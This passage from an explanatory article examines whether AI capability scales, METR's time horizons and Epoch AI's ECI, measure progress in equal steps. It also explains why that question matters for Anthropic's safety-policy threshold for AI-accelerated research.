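| Shape of the fitted curve, for recent models | 50% horizon up to 35% shorter, 80% horizon up to twice as long | METR |
| A consistent error in the human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |
| Counting people's failed attempts | 28 to 47% longer | ErnestScribbler |
| Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length | 80% horizon about ten times shorter | Moss |

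Forecasters should be wary of the published 80% horizons, because METR and Moss disagree even about whether those horizons are too short or too long. The doubling time is much more dependable. None of ErnestScribbler's variations changed it by as much as 10%, and Moss estimated it at 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

The doubling time doesn't change, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. At one doubling every 4.3 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by only about five months. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR's best testers tended to get the hardest tasks, the long tasks would look too short, and horizons would be doubling faster than they appear to. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

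### Does AI capability have a good y-axis?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Critics argued in 2026 that AI capability has no good y-axis (vertical chart axis), because no available measure has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. They gave three main reasons.

The first is that the fitted curve determines the size of the steps. Researchers observe only test scores, so they need the curve to convert scores into capability estimates. Epoch uses the logistic curve, the usual choice, but other S-shaped curves can fit test results about as well. The table compares two improvements on the same test under three curves.

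| Curve | Gain from 90% to 99%, as a multiple of the gain from 50% to 70% |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.8 |
| Cumulative normal, based on the bell curve | 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log, which is lopsided | 1.3 |

This objection is correct, and it matters most for models that score near the top or bottom of their tests. Between 30% and 70% all three curves are fairly straight, so the choice of curve matters less for a model with many scores in that range. The choice also has little effect on the general upward trend. Replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives a similar chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. But a rank is not an amount of capability, since a company could move its best model up a hundred places by releasing a hundred small upgrades first.

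The second reason is that developers of new tests want to tell the latest models apart. If scores rise quickly on a new test, AI may be improving faster, or the test may be better at separating models that are nearly equal. The slope α is supposed to account for this, but it can do so only if every test follows the same curve, merely shifted or stretched.

This could affect one of the main findings from both scales, that progress sped up in 2024. Reasoning models arrived that year, but so did many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, which those models do best. Tests released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's collection similarly combines very short tasks that need a single step with longer ones that need many. The two scales may therefore show the same acceleration partly because they share the same flaw. This explanation is plausible but not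 established, and reasoning models were a large advance. Still, the possibility of a shared flaw makes the time horizon weaker confirmation of the ECI than it appears.

The third reason is that the ECI rises in a straight line while the time horizon rises exponentially. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

| ECI | 130 | 135 | 140 | 145 | 150 |
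|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, relative to the first | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The first row looks like steady progress and the second like an explosion, but each row relabels the other's values without changing their order. The time people need probably grows very quickly as tasks get harder, so a modest gain in ability can add many hours. Hardly anyone believes that Opus 4.6 was a larger advance than everything before Opus 4.5, going back to the first computers, but the seven hours it added in two and a half months would imply this if hours measured capability directly.

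The horizon's growth can be real despite all this. "AI can complete tasks twice as long as it could four months ago" is a claim about tasks and hours, so it can be true whatever one thinks about capability. METR defends the exponential trend on these grounds. It found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. Moss argues that the data can't distinguish between different growth curves, a limitation that matters most to someone extending the trend several years ahead.

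### Is ten times longer always ten times longer?

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether doublings of the time people need for a task measure AI capability, even if hours don't. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, then compared that difficulty with the time people needed.

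In general, longer tasks were harder for AI, and each doubling in length added a similar amount of difficulty, except between two and 30 minutes, where length made almost no difference. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this exception, their predictions for held-back tasks improved on all 12 measures, mainly for systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

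They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of how long a task AI can handle.

These results support part of Epoch's and METR's case, since human time predicts difficulty for AI well and the steps are fairly even outside the flat stretch. But Nguyen and Fithian also measure difficulty with a logistic curve, so the steps are even as measured on that curve. They add that nobody knows whether the pattern continues beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data. A flat stretch among week-long tasks would make horizons rise sharply without much change in ability, and a steep one would slow their growth.

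### When a safety rule depends on equal steps

The size of the steps now has practical consequences. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic will treat this threshold as crossed when capabilities advance twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Checking whether progress is twice as fast requires an interval scale, because it means comparing two differences in capability.

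*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's models had been gaining ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

Suppose a company's models gained 10 ECI points in one year and 20 in the next. The rate of progress doubled only if the later points were on average as large as the earlier ones, but it increased as long as they were more than half as large. The claim that progress sped up is therefore much safer, because it doesn't require the points to be equal in size. The margin is smaller at the low end of METR's range, where a 1.3-fold speed-up would disappear if later points were a quarter smaller than earlier ones.

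METR did not rely on the ECI alone, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how well the conclusion would hold up without the index. Ho and colleagues have shown, using simulated data, that their method can detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. Such a simulation can't test whether a change in the pace of scores reflects a change in the pace of capability.

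### What test-based scales gain and lose

The greatest advantage of these scales over judged ones is that others can check and correct them, as the reanalyses of METR's data show. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the curves, found a stretch where they were wrong and proposed a correction. Nobody could do that with the OECD's rating of 3 for language, because it came from a panel's reasoning rather than a dataset. Repeating a calculation on the same results also gives the same answer, apart from small random variation. Old scores can still change, because Epoch refits every model whenever new results arrive, but anyone can find out why.

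These scales also come with a stated margin of error. An interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is very wide, but it lets a forecaster see how uncertain the estimate is, which a panel's whole-number rating does not. The intervals leave out some kinds of error, though. Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests, and Epoch acknowledges that this may lead it to overestimate some models. Developers can also publish only a model's best results, a risk Epoch reduces by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

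Neither scale has a fixed top, and the ECI can keep rising as long as someone writes harder tests. In practice, the supply of hard tests limits both scales. METR, for example, eventually had too few long tasks to measure the best models.

The biggest drawback of estimating scales from test results is that they cover fewer abilities than judged scales. The ECI needs tests with scores between 0 and 1, so it can't include abilities that nobody has learned to test, such as much of social interaction. Time horizons need tasks whose length predicts whether AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak link between length and success for understanding videos, and they suggest that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty for robots either. A judged scale can give such fields a rough score.

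Work that requires judgement is hard to cover for the same reason. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. The same models can complete week-long programming tasks when a computer can check the answer.

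An ECI score also doesn't come with a written description of what a model can do, and a high score doesn't show whether a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial in which six models did real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.
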